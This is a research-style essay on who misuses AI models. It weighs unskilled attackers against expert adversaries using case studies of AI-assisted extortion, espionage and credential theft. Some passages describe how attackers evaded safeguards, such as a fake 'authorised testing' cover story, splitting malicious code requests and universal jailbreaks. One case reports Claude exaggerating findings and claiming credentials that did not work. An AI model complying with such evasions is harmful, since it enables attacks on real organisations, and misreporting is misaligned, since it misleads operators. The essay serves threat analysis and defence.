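# Low-skill attackers and expert adversaries in the misuse of AI models

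## Who attacks, and what "skill" means

Large language models are AI systems that write text and computer code. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer them to the public, and some users try to do harm with them. They write fraudulent emails, harass people they know or break into computer networks, and a few may want help with a biological weapon. A provider with a limited safety budget has to decide which of these people to defend against. Engineers who spend a month hardening a model against a foreign intelligence service have a month less to work on stopping fraud. A filter that stops a curious teenager may do little against a determined professional, while it blocks harmless questions from many chemistry students.

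In security, a threat model states who might attack, what they want, what they can do, and which harms a defence should prevent. Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to harm others or to break the provider's rules on harmful use, so a model's own mistakes don't count. Safeguards are everything a provider does to prevent misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical set: training the model to refuse, checking the identity of account holders, screening the model's inputs and outputs, banning accounts, paying people who report weaknesses, and patching those weaknesses quickly. A jailbreak is an input or procedure that makes a model answer a request that the developer's training or filters were meant to block.

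Many of these safeguards work only while the provider runs the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers that training produced, and run the model without the developer's supervision. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer can't ban such a user or recall the model, and that the user can retrain it until it stops refusing. Some agent frameworks built for attacking computer systems are also free to download. This software lets a model plan, use tools and carry out many steps without a person directing each one.

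Uplift is how much more harm an actor can do with a model than with the other tools available. A model provides little uplift if it only explains what any search engine would have found. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) looks for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as one that compares people who have a model with a baseline, such as people who have the internet but no AI.

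### Three groups that overlap

Ordinary users, who have no special technical skill and no criminal business, sometimes use public models harmfully. In early 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, treat this as harm that a product makes possible "out of the box", because Grok had so few restrictions that nobody needed expertise to get the images.

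Opportunistic criminals attack whatever target is easiest, to make money or cause disruption, and they mostly use tools that other people made. Skilled actors could plan and carry out a serious attack without AI. They include state-backed groups, such as a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic caught using its model Claude against more than twenty organisations, many of them in Ukraine.

Attackers don't always fit into one group. *A "sophisticated attack"?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) observes that some criminal gangs work with a state's tacit support, or at least its indifference, as long as they attack targets abroad. An abusive partner who buys a surveillance tool is both an ordinary person and a customer of the crime trade. CyberScoop highlighted one of the operations that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, an "exploit foundry", or workshop for code that breaks into systems,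 run by Chinese undergraduates. A simple split between novices and experts also leaves out the people in between. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies these mid-tier actors as the ones who gain most from AI.

### What "sophisticated" runs together

Companies and police forces often call attackers "sophisticated". Collier and Clayton collected cases in which this was plainly wrong. After hackers stole customer details from the British internet provider TalkTalk in 2015, the company told its customers that the criminals were very smart and their attacks ever more sophisticated. The attackers were teenagers using a method that had existed since before they were born. The regulator later fined TalkTalk £400,000, then a record, for neglecting basic security. Almost everyone involved in such a case benefits from the word "sophisticated". It makes the attacker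 look clever and the victim blameless, gives the police a reason for not having caught anyone, and helps security firms sell their products.

The word covers at least four separate things:

- Domain skill is competence in the harmful activity itself, such as intrusion, fraud or biology.
- Evasion skill is competence at getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.
- Resources are money, time, equipment and other people.
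- Intent is what someone wants to do, and how much trouble they will take over it.

State-backed intruders show why resources should be considered separately from skill. The security industry calls these groups "advanced persistent threats", but Collier and Clayton repeat a common remark in the industry that there is little advanced about them. They keep trying known weaknesses until a defender makes a mistake. A lone criminal with the same knowledge but only two weeks to spend is a much smaller problem.

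Zhang splits resources further into organisation, infrastructure, money and time, and adds two kinds of skill. None of the resulting six attributes measures intent, and each has its own scale. The money scale runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and the time scale from less than a day to more than six months. Zhang scores the attributes separately because an attacker can be strong in one and weak in another. A small cell of home-grown extremists, for example, might have little money and no laboratory but plenty of knowledge and patience. Zhang's category for skill with AI covers evasion skill as well as running a model on one's own machines, building software around it and altering its parameters.

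Clymer and colleagues include intent in their method for estimating how much risk remains once safeguards are in place. They begin with a curve that gives a novice's chance of causing large-scale harm after a given number of hours' work. Next, they have testers attack the safeguards and measure how many harmful requests each tester gets the model to answer per hour spent on evasion. The hours needed for evasion shift the novice's curve, because part of the effort now goes into getting past the safeguards. Finally, they estimate the range of hours novices would be willing to spend and average the shifted curve over it to get the chance that an attempt succeeds.

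Suppose a model would save a would-be attacker 200 hours of work, but getting past its safeguards takes 300 hours. However determined he is, he is better off without the model. If someone finds a way past the safeguards that takes ten hours, using the model saves him 190 hours, and people who would never have put in the full effort may now think an attack is worth trying.

The method covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Others use the word differently. Zhang collected every description of an attacker who might use a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from the safety policies that twelve AI developers had published by April 2026. OpenAI's "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic describes people who might hold an undergraduate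 degree in science or engineering. Magic, a smaller developer, describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker in either area. So two companies can both report that a model gives novices little help but mean quite different people.

### Domain skill and evasion skill come apart

The two kinds of skill are easy to confuse because an intelligence agency may have both. The invented cases below show all four combinations.

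| | Low evasion skill | High evasion skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Low domain skill** | A man who wants to frighten a former partner types his request into a chatbot in plain words and accepts whatever it gives him | A teenager who collects jailbreaks for sport can get past a filter but knows no biology |
| **High domain skill** | A biologist with a doctorate and a grudge asks directly, meets a refusal and doesn't know what to try next | A state intrusion team breaks into networks for a living and employs people who specialise in getting models to cooperate |

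Even a modest filter helps against the biologist, who could have acted on the answer. The teenager gets an answer but can't tell whether it is right. *Hacking with AI* (2024), from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, reports a small experiment in which this problem arose. In June 2023 four people, three of whom had never written code, tried to solve hacking puzzles with either ChatGPT or a search engine. The safeguards made ChatGPT less useful to the beginners, who were still much better at getting round the safeguards than at spotting false answers. An experiment with four people and a 2023 model is limited evidence about current systems.

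People can also move to another column without learning anything. Clymer and colleagues describe a "universal jailbreak", a simple recipe that anyone can use to make a model answer any question as if it had no safeguards. If the teenager posts one online, the biologist only has to copy it. Domain skill is harder to pass on. Zhang cites research which found that weapons programmes were held back by a lack of tacit knowledge, the hands-on kind that people can't fully write down. For the most dangerous subjects, then, the biologist with a jailbreak is probably a bigger worry than the teenager, who would still lack much of that knowledge after reading a textbook.

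### The script kiddie and the crime trade

People worried about unskilled attackers long before language models existed. According to Hughes and colleagues, computer crime in the 1980s was the work of a few fairly skilled enthusiasts who met on electronic bulletin boards and built their own tools. The web brought in far more people during the 1990s. Many newcomers ran programs that others had written, with little idea of how they worked, and more experienced members called them "script kiddies", or "skids". Some treated this as an apprenticeship and went on to become skilled themselves.

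A market grew up to serve low-skill attackers. The early tools were hard to use, so sellers ended up helping customers set them up, and eventually they made more money selling the tool and the help together as a service. *Cybercrime as a Service*, a review of research on this trade, defines the model as a technically skilled person offering a complete attack to non-technical customers for a subscription fee. With ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, the seller may supply the malicious program, a dashboard for tracking progress and storage for stolen data. The customer still has to get the program onto the victim's machines, set the ransom and launder the money. Other services are cheaper. In 2019, someone knocked the British Labour Party's website offline several times with a kind of attack that costs a few pounds.

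Researchers often describe this economy as a core and a periphery. As *Crime is boring* summarises the model, a very small number of highly skilled people turn weaknesses in software into tools, and a much larger number of script kiddies buy and use them. Collier and Clayton add a group between the two, which they call entrepreneurs, who buy tools and services and build a business on them. In their account, entrepreneurs make up the vast majority of those who do direct, serious harm, and they succeed through marketing and persistence more than technical knowledge. One of their examples is a fraud that the police and the judge both called sophisticated. In 2020, a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire set up a fake gift-voucher website, bought Google adverts so that it appeared above the real one, and took £6,000 in a week.

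Criminals could buy domain skill long before they could get it from a chatbot, and that changes what counts as uplift. If an unskilled criminal can already rent a working attack, a model that helps him write a worse one adds nothing. A model adds something if it is cheaper than the service, covers a step that the seller leaves to the customer, or helps with a kind of harm that nobody sells. Biological weapons are the obvious candidate for this last case, which is one reason arguments about script kiddies in hacking don't fully apply to biology.

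### The evidence and the four views

Four kinds of evidence bear on which attackers matter most, and each has gaps. Providers and security firms publish threat-intelligence reports on malicious operations they have found and stopped. Incident databases collect cases in which an AI system failed or someone misused it. Researchers who study criminal forums read what offenders tell one another, as Hughes and colleagues did with an archive of more than 100 million posts. In controlled trials, researchers give a model to one group of people but not another, then compare how well the two groups do the same task.

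People draw different threat models from this evidence. Some think unskilled attackers are the main danger, because there are so many of them and a model can supply the knowledge they lack. Others worry most about skilled actors, who can get past safeguards and know how to turn partial help into a serious attack. Still others think most of the harm comes from easy, everyday misuse such as fraud, harassment and sexual images, which takes hardly any skill. The newest view is that skill is no longer a useful way to identify dangerous users. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, meaning how far actors get AI to link the stages of an attack, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones.

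## The view that unskilled attackers are the main danger

People who worry most about unskilled attackers usually argue in four steps:

1. Many people would do serious harm if they could.
2. They haven't, because they lack the skill for an attack or the labour to carry it out.
3. AI models now supply both, cheaply, to almost anyone.
4. So serious attacks will multiply, and people who couldn't have attacked before will carry out many of them.

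The conclusion predicts both more attacks and new attackers, and one could happen without the other. If AI mostly helps existing criminals attack more victims, attacks will multiply but the attackers will be the same people. A provider that had spent its budget on stopping beginners would then have spent it badly. So in each case it matters whether the attacker lacked skill, or had the skill but lacked staff and money, and what they would have managed without the model.

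### Too few attackers for the targets

The 2016 breach of Uber, the taxi app, illustrates the labour shortage well. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) describes how two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that tried leaked logins on GitHub, a site where companies keep their software code. More than 100,000 of the logins worked. The pair listed the organisations they could now get into, sorted the list by how popular each one's website was, and found Uber at the top. They had time to use only one other login before police arrested them, so more than 99.99% of the working logins went unused.

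The pair could hire someone with the one skill they were missing, but they lacked time. With a team of AI agents, they could have worked down the spreadsheet. Sanabria argues that an ordinary company used to be fairly safe because there were so many targets and so few criminals. The Uber case probably slightly overstates how much difference agents would make. The pair began with the most popular names, so the logins further down were presumably worth less, and many may have led to nothing anyone would pay for. The arrests also cut the project short, and AI agents wouldn't have prevented them.

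For someone who only wants money, an attack is worth making when the chance of success, multiplied by the possible takings, exceeds the cost of trying. Anthropic argues that AI agents lower the cost and leave the possible takings about the same. Targets that weren't worth attacking then become worthwhile, and criminals can attack more of them with less attention to each.

None of this favours beginners in particular. When Sanabria first wrote about AI and the shortage of criminal labour, a few months after ChatGPT came out, he was thinking mainly of professional gangs. He now thinks both gangs and script kiddies seem to benefit.

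### How companies put the claim

Anthropic states the view boldly in a September 2026 heading, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Under the heading, it writes mostly about labour and tools, where it says AI has closed the gap between well-funded state operations and individuals. It also mentions skill, saying that a hacktivist, some criminals and a state spy each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

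Google's threat-intelligence group talks mostly about resources. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, AI lets attackers work at a scale more typical of large, well-funded groups. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, says he expects "a scaled, faster adversary". Google's claim is weaker than Anthropic's, because an attacker can be short of money and staff and still be an excellent hacker.

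Amazon comes closest to saying that people with little skill are now dangerous. In CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*, Amazon's chief security officer says that AI makes "certain types of attacks more accessible to less sophisticated actors". The qualifier "certain types" matters because the attacker he was discussing did badly against well-defended networks.

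### Attackers who lacked skill

Some of the least skilled attackers that researchers have found were using Cairn, a free framework for AI agents. The user types in a goal and AI models try to reach it. Researchers at NorForge, a consulting firm, found copies of Cairn that criminals had forgotten to secure, and could read the instructions. Some were as simple as "fetch credit cards" or "fetch crypto". Sanabria recounts that these were enough for Cairn to find both.

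Cairn failed about 90% of the time. But trying each target cost only $4.17, or roughly $50 per successful break-in, which implies that about one attempt in twelve worked. The attackers would make money as long as the average victim was worth more than $50 to them.

These attackers probably couldn't have broken into a company by themselves, although someone knew enough to equip Cairn with tools made for hacking competitions. Without Cairn, they could still have bought stolen card numbers from another criminal. Their victims had left very basic weaknesses open, so a competent intruder might have got in eventually, but because of Cairn, someone actually did. This kind of research also has a selection bias, since NorForge could only watch criminals careless enough to leave their control panels open.

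Amazon reported a much larger case. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which guard the edge of company networks, in more than 55 countries. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes the attack in unusual detail because the attacker had left plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server.

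The attacker looked for FortiGate devices whose login pages faced the internet, tried common passwords, and got in where the owner required only a password. They didn't exploit any flaw in FortiGate itself. Models from at least two companies wrote tools, planned attacks step by step and suggested where to go next inside a victim's network. In several organisations the attacker took the complete database of user credentials. They also targeted backup servers, as criminals often do before locking a victim's files.

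AWS rates the attacker's own ability as low to medium. The attacker could run standard tools but couldn't fix a failed attack or think of another way in when the plan didn't suit the network. Their notes record repeated failures against already-patched software. When a network had decent defences, they moved on to an easier one.

This is good evidence for the view because AWS could judge the attacker's skill from the attacker's own files. The attacker wasn't a complete beginner, though. Without AI, they could still have guessed passwords on some FortiGate devices, since the method is well known and the scanning tools are free, but they would have struggled to reach 600 devices in under six weeks and sort through everything they took. AWS says the amount of custom software would normally suggest a well-funded team of developers.

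Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who sold ransomware written by AI and depended on Claude to produce it. Anthropic says that people with few technical skills have used AI for complex work, such as developing ransomware, that used to take years of training. The case fits the argument about skill well, but the effect on victims is harder to see. Criminals could already rent ransomware from other sellers, so if Claude had refused, the customers could have gone to a competitor. An extra seller might still do some harm by pushing prices down or finding customers the others had missed.

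Anthropic saw an even clearer dependence on AI among North Koreans who take remote technology jobs under false pretences to earn money for their government. They appeared unable to do basic technical tasks or write professional messages without it. But they were part of a state-backed scheme rather than amateurs acting alone.

### Small operations that had skill

Several of the cases people cite for this view involve only a few attackers, but ones who were probably skilled. In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that one criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to extort at least 17 organisations in about a month. They included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude looked for weak points, collected passwords, disguised malware and went through the stolen files. It then used the victims' financial records to work out how much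 to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000.

Anthropic concludes that a single operator with AI can now have the impact of a whole criminal team, but such an operator need not be a beginner. This one had given Claude a file of standing instructions, with preferred methods for several stages of a break-in, a checklist for each new network and a scheme for choosing victims. The file also contained a cover story about authorised security testing, which suggests some skill at evasion. A beginner wouldn't have known what to put in most of the file, although they might have copied it or had a model write it. Without Claude, this person could probably have extorted somebody, but extorting seventeen organisations in a month would have been a great deal of work.

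In spring 2026 a lone French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic labels GTG-50029, used Claude against European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist used stolen keys to AI services and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The stolen data included a mailbox of 15,000 messages and about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, with information on people's political opinions. The hacktivist combined material from the break-ins with tens of millions of rows of data from older leaks, then published a search engine on the dark web where visitors could look up people connected with the targeted political movement by name.

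Anthropic presents this as a case of AI turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced persistent threats, but some details suggest a more capable person. The hacktivist built a custom tool to find and test exposed keys, and tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back. They also got into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress.

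Claude helped write and debug the code that exploited the flaw, so it's hard to tell how much of the skill was the hacktivist's. AI more clearly took the place of colleagues, since one person built the whole search engine, including the software that loaded leaked data, matched records from different leaks and ranked the results. Without a model, a capable activist could have broken into a few of these sites and dumped the files online, but the searchable register of names, which may be the most harmful part, would have taken one person far longer.

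The suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters are even harder to call unskilled. ShinyHunters is a criminal collective known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it, and Anthropic describes the people in this case as "advanced threat actors". One of them used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for access keys that developers had left inside. Another broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, which work like temporary passes, for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

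One attacker claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 by reporting security flaws to two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. Companies pay such rewards for real discoveries, so if the claim is true, the attacker had marketable skills.

The affiliates made clumsy mistakes too. The one who collected the apps exposed the address of their own server and several access tokens. Anthropic adds that the operators often may not have understood the systems they had entered, and left the details to the AI. So Claude supplied knowledge as well as labour. The operators knew how to get in and make money from stolen data, and Claude worked out how each unfamiliar system was put together. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, so the operators would presumably have kept stealing without Claude, but more slowly and from fewer companies.

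Describing attackers by occupation can also make them seem less skilled than they are. The Chinese undergraduates who ran the exploit foundry were studying in a school of computer and communication engineering. According to Anthropic, one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another.

In September 2026, Google revealed the fastest of these campaigns, by an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud systems. Using a coding chatbot and written instructions for AI agents, the attacker planned and completed a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. According to ITPro, the agents managed the scanning and fixed problems as they came up, and the attacker stole thousands of credentials belonging to third parties.

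SecurityWeek attributes this campaign to TeamPCP, a criminal group that plants malicious code in widely used software packages, but that may be a mistake. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) and The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) do not name the attacker, and both discuss TeamPCP separately.

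The attacker had broken into a cloud system and written playbooks for the agents before setting them to work, both of which suggest experience. A skilled criminal could have carried out the same theft without AI, but would have needed helpers or much more than an afternoon. This case fits Google's point about scale better than the view that unskilled attackers are the main danger.

### Whether more attackers means more serious attacks

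It is hard to check how many people would do serious harm if they could. Unskilled people could rent working attacks before chatbots existed, but most never did. Some may have found the services too expensive or too hard to use, and those people could start attacking with AI's help. Others had no wish to hurt anyone or were afraid of prison, and a better tool won't change that. Anthropic says the cases it published are its most notable and novel ones and aren't typical misuse, so they can't be used to estimate these numbers.

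Free agent frameworks are the best reason to expect more unskilled attackers. ARTEX, for example, is meant for penetration testing, in which someone tries to break into a system to find its weaknesses, but an attacker can also give it an objective and leave AI agents to pursue it. *Inside ARTEX* (2026), from the security firm Check Point, identified 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible. The FBI has issued a warning about it. *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (gHale, 2026) reports that attackers have used ARTEX since at least August 2026 against manufacturers, financial firms, governments, healthcare organisations and others around the world. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from Cisco's security research arm, Talos, warns that misuse of such frameworks is "lowering the skill threshold for attackers".

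We can't infer the number of criminals from the number of installations, because some of those systems may belong to honest testers and one person can run several. The FBI's list of industries doesn't show how skilled the attackers were either. But the tools are improving and spreading quickly. In September, as SiliconANGLE reported, Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against a real target. By mid-November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", described attackers as increasingly deploying autonomous teams of agents.

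More attackers won't necessarily mean more of the worst attacks. Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins it investigated, a person had directed every step. The attacker's own knowledge also seems to matter. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* examined files that criminals had produced while working with AI, found wide differences in sophistication, and linked them to how much the criminals knew.

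On present evidence, the clearest effect of AI is to increase the number of attacks on badly defended targets. These attacks can still be serious, because many organisations that people depend on have weak security. The targets of the 2025 extortion campaign included government bodies and emergency services. Lack of skill can even make an attacker more dangerous. Sanabria worries that script kiddies will use these tools at random, without knowing how much damage they could do and often without caring. A professional extortionist usually wants the victim to stay in business long enough to pay, whereas someone who types a two-word goal into an agent framework may not know that the network they are attacking belongs to a hospital.

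The argument applies less well to physical violence. In hacking, a model can supply both the skill and the labour, because an AI agent can break into a network by itself. A person who wants to poison or bomb someone still has to get the materials, handle them and carry out the attack. A model could help with information and planning, but it would save the attacker far less of the work.

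## The view that skilled attackers matter most

People who worry most about skilled attackers make two claims that are easily confused. The first is that a model multiplies existing skill, so experts gain more from it than beginners do. The second is the security engineers' rule that a defence should be judged against the strongest attacker who will try to get past it.

Someone can accept either claim without the other. A criminologist might find that experienced hackers benefit most from chatbots and still want providers to spend their money on stopping everyday fraud. An engineer might test a filter against the best attackers she can hire, yet expect beginners to do most of the damage once they can copy an expert's jailbreak online. Evidence about attackers can show who gains most from a model, but whether to follow the engineers' rule also depends on what a provider can afford and what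 the strongest attackers would do if they were shut out.

### Why a model might help experts most

People who worry most about skilled attackers think AI models work more like a multiplier on ability than a fixed addition to it. If a beginner scores 1 as an attacker and an expert scores 10, a model that triples everyone's score raises them to 3 and 30. If the model instead adds 10 points to everyone's score, the beginner reaches 11 and can do what only experts could do before.

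Hughes and colleagues come close to saying this about the criminal underground, where they found that AI coding tools mainly helped people who already had skills and gave beginners little they couldn't get from ready-made scripts. Their distinction between two ways of programming with AI helps explain why. In "vibe coding", the user describes a program in ordinary language and pays little attention to how the model structures it. The program may soon work, but faults build up, and the user can lose the time they saved as they track down increasingly obscure ones. In "vibe engineering", an experienced user knows roughly where the program should go, asks for one small step at a time and acts more like a manager.

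An attacker, too, must know what to ask for next and notice when the answer is wrong. In hacking, though, the result often shows whether the answer was right. An AI agent can try a stolen password and move on if it fails, without anybody understanding why. The criminals who told Cairn to "fetch crypto" didn't have to judge its code. Expertise should therefore matter most where mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to see, as in espionage, where one clumsy attempt can alert the victim. Hughes and colleagues left state groups out of their study, so the evidence on espionage comes mainly from the companies whose models the spies used.

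### What GTG-1002's operators still did

The best-known case is GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for a Chinese state-sponsored group that it detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

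The group had built a framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small tasks for several copies of Claude. The copies mapped networks, looked for flaws, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data. Their tools were mostly free programs that security testers use every day.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper, and what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions like this in each campaign.

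Those percentages leave out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, says that people had to do this and that it was the hardest part of the operation. He thinks the attacks would have taken a team of about ten without the framework. The operators also had to check Claude's work, because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work. Someone who couldn't tell real findings from invented ones would have wasted a lot of time.

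The GTG-1002 case is good evidence that skilled attackers could do more with AI in 2025. It is weaker evidence about today, because a group only has to build a framework once. By September 2026, Anthropic was warning that free frameworks such as PentAGI provide much of what GTG-1002 built. An attacker who downloads one still has to check the results, but can skip much of the work that Klein called the hardest.

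Many security researchers were unconvinced by the original disclosure. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) raises the questions of what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded, and whether a more hands-on campaign would have done better. Dan Tentler, who runs the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, complained on LinkedIn that the methods were all off the shelf and that Anthropic had published no technical traces for defenders to look for. Klein replied that Anthropic shares those privately.

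The low success rate is hard to interpret because nobody knows how often GTG-1002 gets into comparable targets without AI. The French-speaking hacktivist got into a third of the chosen targets, which is probably a better rate. That doesn't necessarily mean the hacktivist is more skilled than a Chinese state team, since many of the victims were presumably much easier to break into. A low rate is also easier to accept if each failure takes an operator only a few minutes. Exposure was probably a bigger problem for the group than lost time, since Anthropic eventually detected its sustained activity and banned its accounts.

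The complaint about missing evidence is stronger. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, pointed out that outsiders still didn't know how often people had to step in, or which tasks AI had sped up. They also can't check the figure of 80 to 90%. But later evidence has weakened the broader doubt about whether AI could carry out a long chain of attack steps at all. Within a year, Google had described the attacker whose agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours.

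### A Russian group that kept rebuilding its malware

Anthropic caught GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation, targeting more than 20 organisations. The targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies and defence companies. Anthropic's evidence fits public reporting that links the operation to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian hacking group.

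Defenders usually make spying harder by learning to recognise the spies' malware, which forces the spies to write something new. GTG-20006 used AI agents to do that rewriting. The agents monitored whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if one had, kept altering and rebuilding it until it went undetected. Anthropic says this shifts the burden back to defenders, "at least in theory", because they now have to keep up with automated changes.

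The people involved mainly adjusted the written instructions that drove these workflows. They also directed Claude during some break-ins, as it ran commands on victims' systems and collected passwords. Someone also decided what was worth stealing. The group took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It stole the complete development kit for a vision system from one drone company, then spent several days working out the system's parts, its suppliers and the details of a product the company hadn't announced. It also broke into at least three businesses that run guest wifi for hotels, and used them to reach travellers connected with Ukraine.

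This is the most convincing case for the idea that AI multiplies skill. A beginner with the same agents might also have stolen the drone files, but probably wouldn't have thought of reaching a Ukrainian official through a hotel's wifi supplier. A beginner would also have had no use for a list of drone parts, while a Russian intelligence customer presumably does. Without Claude, the group would still have spied on Ukraine, but probably on fewer targets and with longer gaps whenever a security company caught its malware.

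### Undergraduates who searched for unknown flaws

GTG-10007, the exploit foundry, is much harder to classify as low-skill or expert. Anthropic calls it a sustained espionage operation by Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha. It targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions. Two of its operators were the undergraduates described earlier.

The group used Claude to look for zero-days, flaws that a product's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Agents took apart the software inside network and security devices, guessed where it might be weak, wrote attack code and tested it on copies of the product in the group's laboratory. When the code failed, the agents revised it and tried again. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The operators confirmed several unknown flaws in a major security product of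 the kind that companies install to detect intruders.

Other agents worked while the operators were away. Thirteen collected material on a schedule from public websites, including American military pages, and another process summarised the results in the style of an intelligence report. The operators built and maintained these systems, read their output and took over during break-ins. They worked by hand only on victims inside China. The group also obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia, presumably through its automated workflows.

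It is unclear how skilled these people are. The student who was interviewing for an offensive hacking job could perhaps have carried out a serious attack without AI. But few undergraduates could find a dozen possible flaws in commercial security devices in a month, which is the part of the operation that looks most like a state laboratory's work. Anthropic doesn't give the backgrounds of the other operators, who may have known much more. The targets don't settle the question either, because the material the group collected matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but its victims included an education company and a retailer.

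A provider would have ranked these two students well below GTG-20006 by qualifications, but might have ranked them above it by what they produced. The case suggests that a few years of relevant study and a good model can now be enough for work that used to take specialists. It doesn't show that skill is irrelevant, since the students knew enough to set up a laboratory and tell agents what to look for.

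### Google's findings on state groups and a criminal zero-day

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that state-backed hackers were using Google's Gemini models mostly as assistants. An Iranian group gave Gemini a target's biography and asked it to invent a person the target would want to talk to. North Koreans who pose as recruiters looked up job roles and salaries at defence companies. One Chinese group asked for help with code several days a week, and Gemini refused requests that broke Google's rules. In all these cases, people ran the operation themselves. Google had not yet seen state groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities" that changed the overall threat.

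By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting more ambitious uses of AI. APT45, a North Korean group, had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check the code for attacking them. Google thinks the group would have struggled to manage so many attacks without AI. A suspected Chinese group had used agent frameworks against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One framework kept a running record of its findings about the target and switched between tools by itself. People still chose the targets and assembled the software, but they left much of the searching to the agents.

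The same report describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes was developed with AI. Well-known criminals had joined forces to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, on a popular free tool for managing computers over the web. It required a valid login, so the criminals still had to get passwords. Google found the exploit and worked with the tool's makers, and may have stopped the attack before it began.

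Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it, though it doesn't think the model was Gemini. The program had many explanatory comments, a textbook-like layout and a made-up severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a chatbot for the code.

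Google's better argument is based on the type of flaw, an exception the developer had written that contradicted the tool's own security rule. Ordinary scanning programs tend to miss mistakes like this, which don't cause crashes, but a language model can read the code and detect that it doesn't do what the developer intended.

Hughes and colleagues observe that the criminal underground rarely if ever invents new kinds of exploit. Researchers, security companies and governments develop them, and criminals adapt the results. A single method of bypassing a login check doesn't disprove this, but it suggests that experienced criminals may soon depend less on other people's discoveries.

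### Old methods at higher speed

In October 2025 OpenAI took a calmer view. Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and don't gain new offensive abilities from OpenAI's models. They based this judgement on cases described in the report.

One was a Russian-speaking malware developer. Some of his requests required deep knowledge of Windows, while others were for simple tasks such as generating passwords in bulk. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so he asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. Another group worked in Chinese and chose targets that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, including Taiwan's semiconductor industry. It used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in several languages and to repair its tools. Its members discussed encryption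 in detail but protected their malware's traffic with a simple fixed key. OpenAI calls this the work of a "technically competent but unsophisticated actor", which suggests that people who work for a state aren't always highly skilled.

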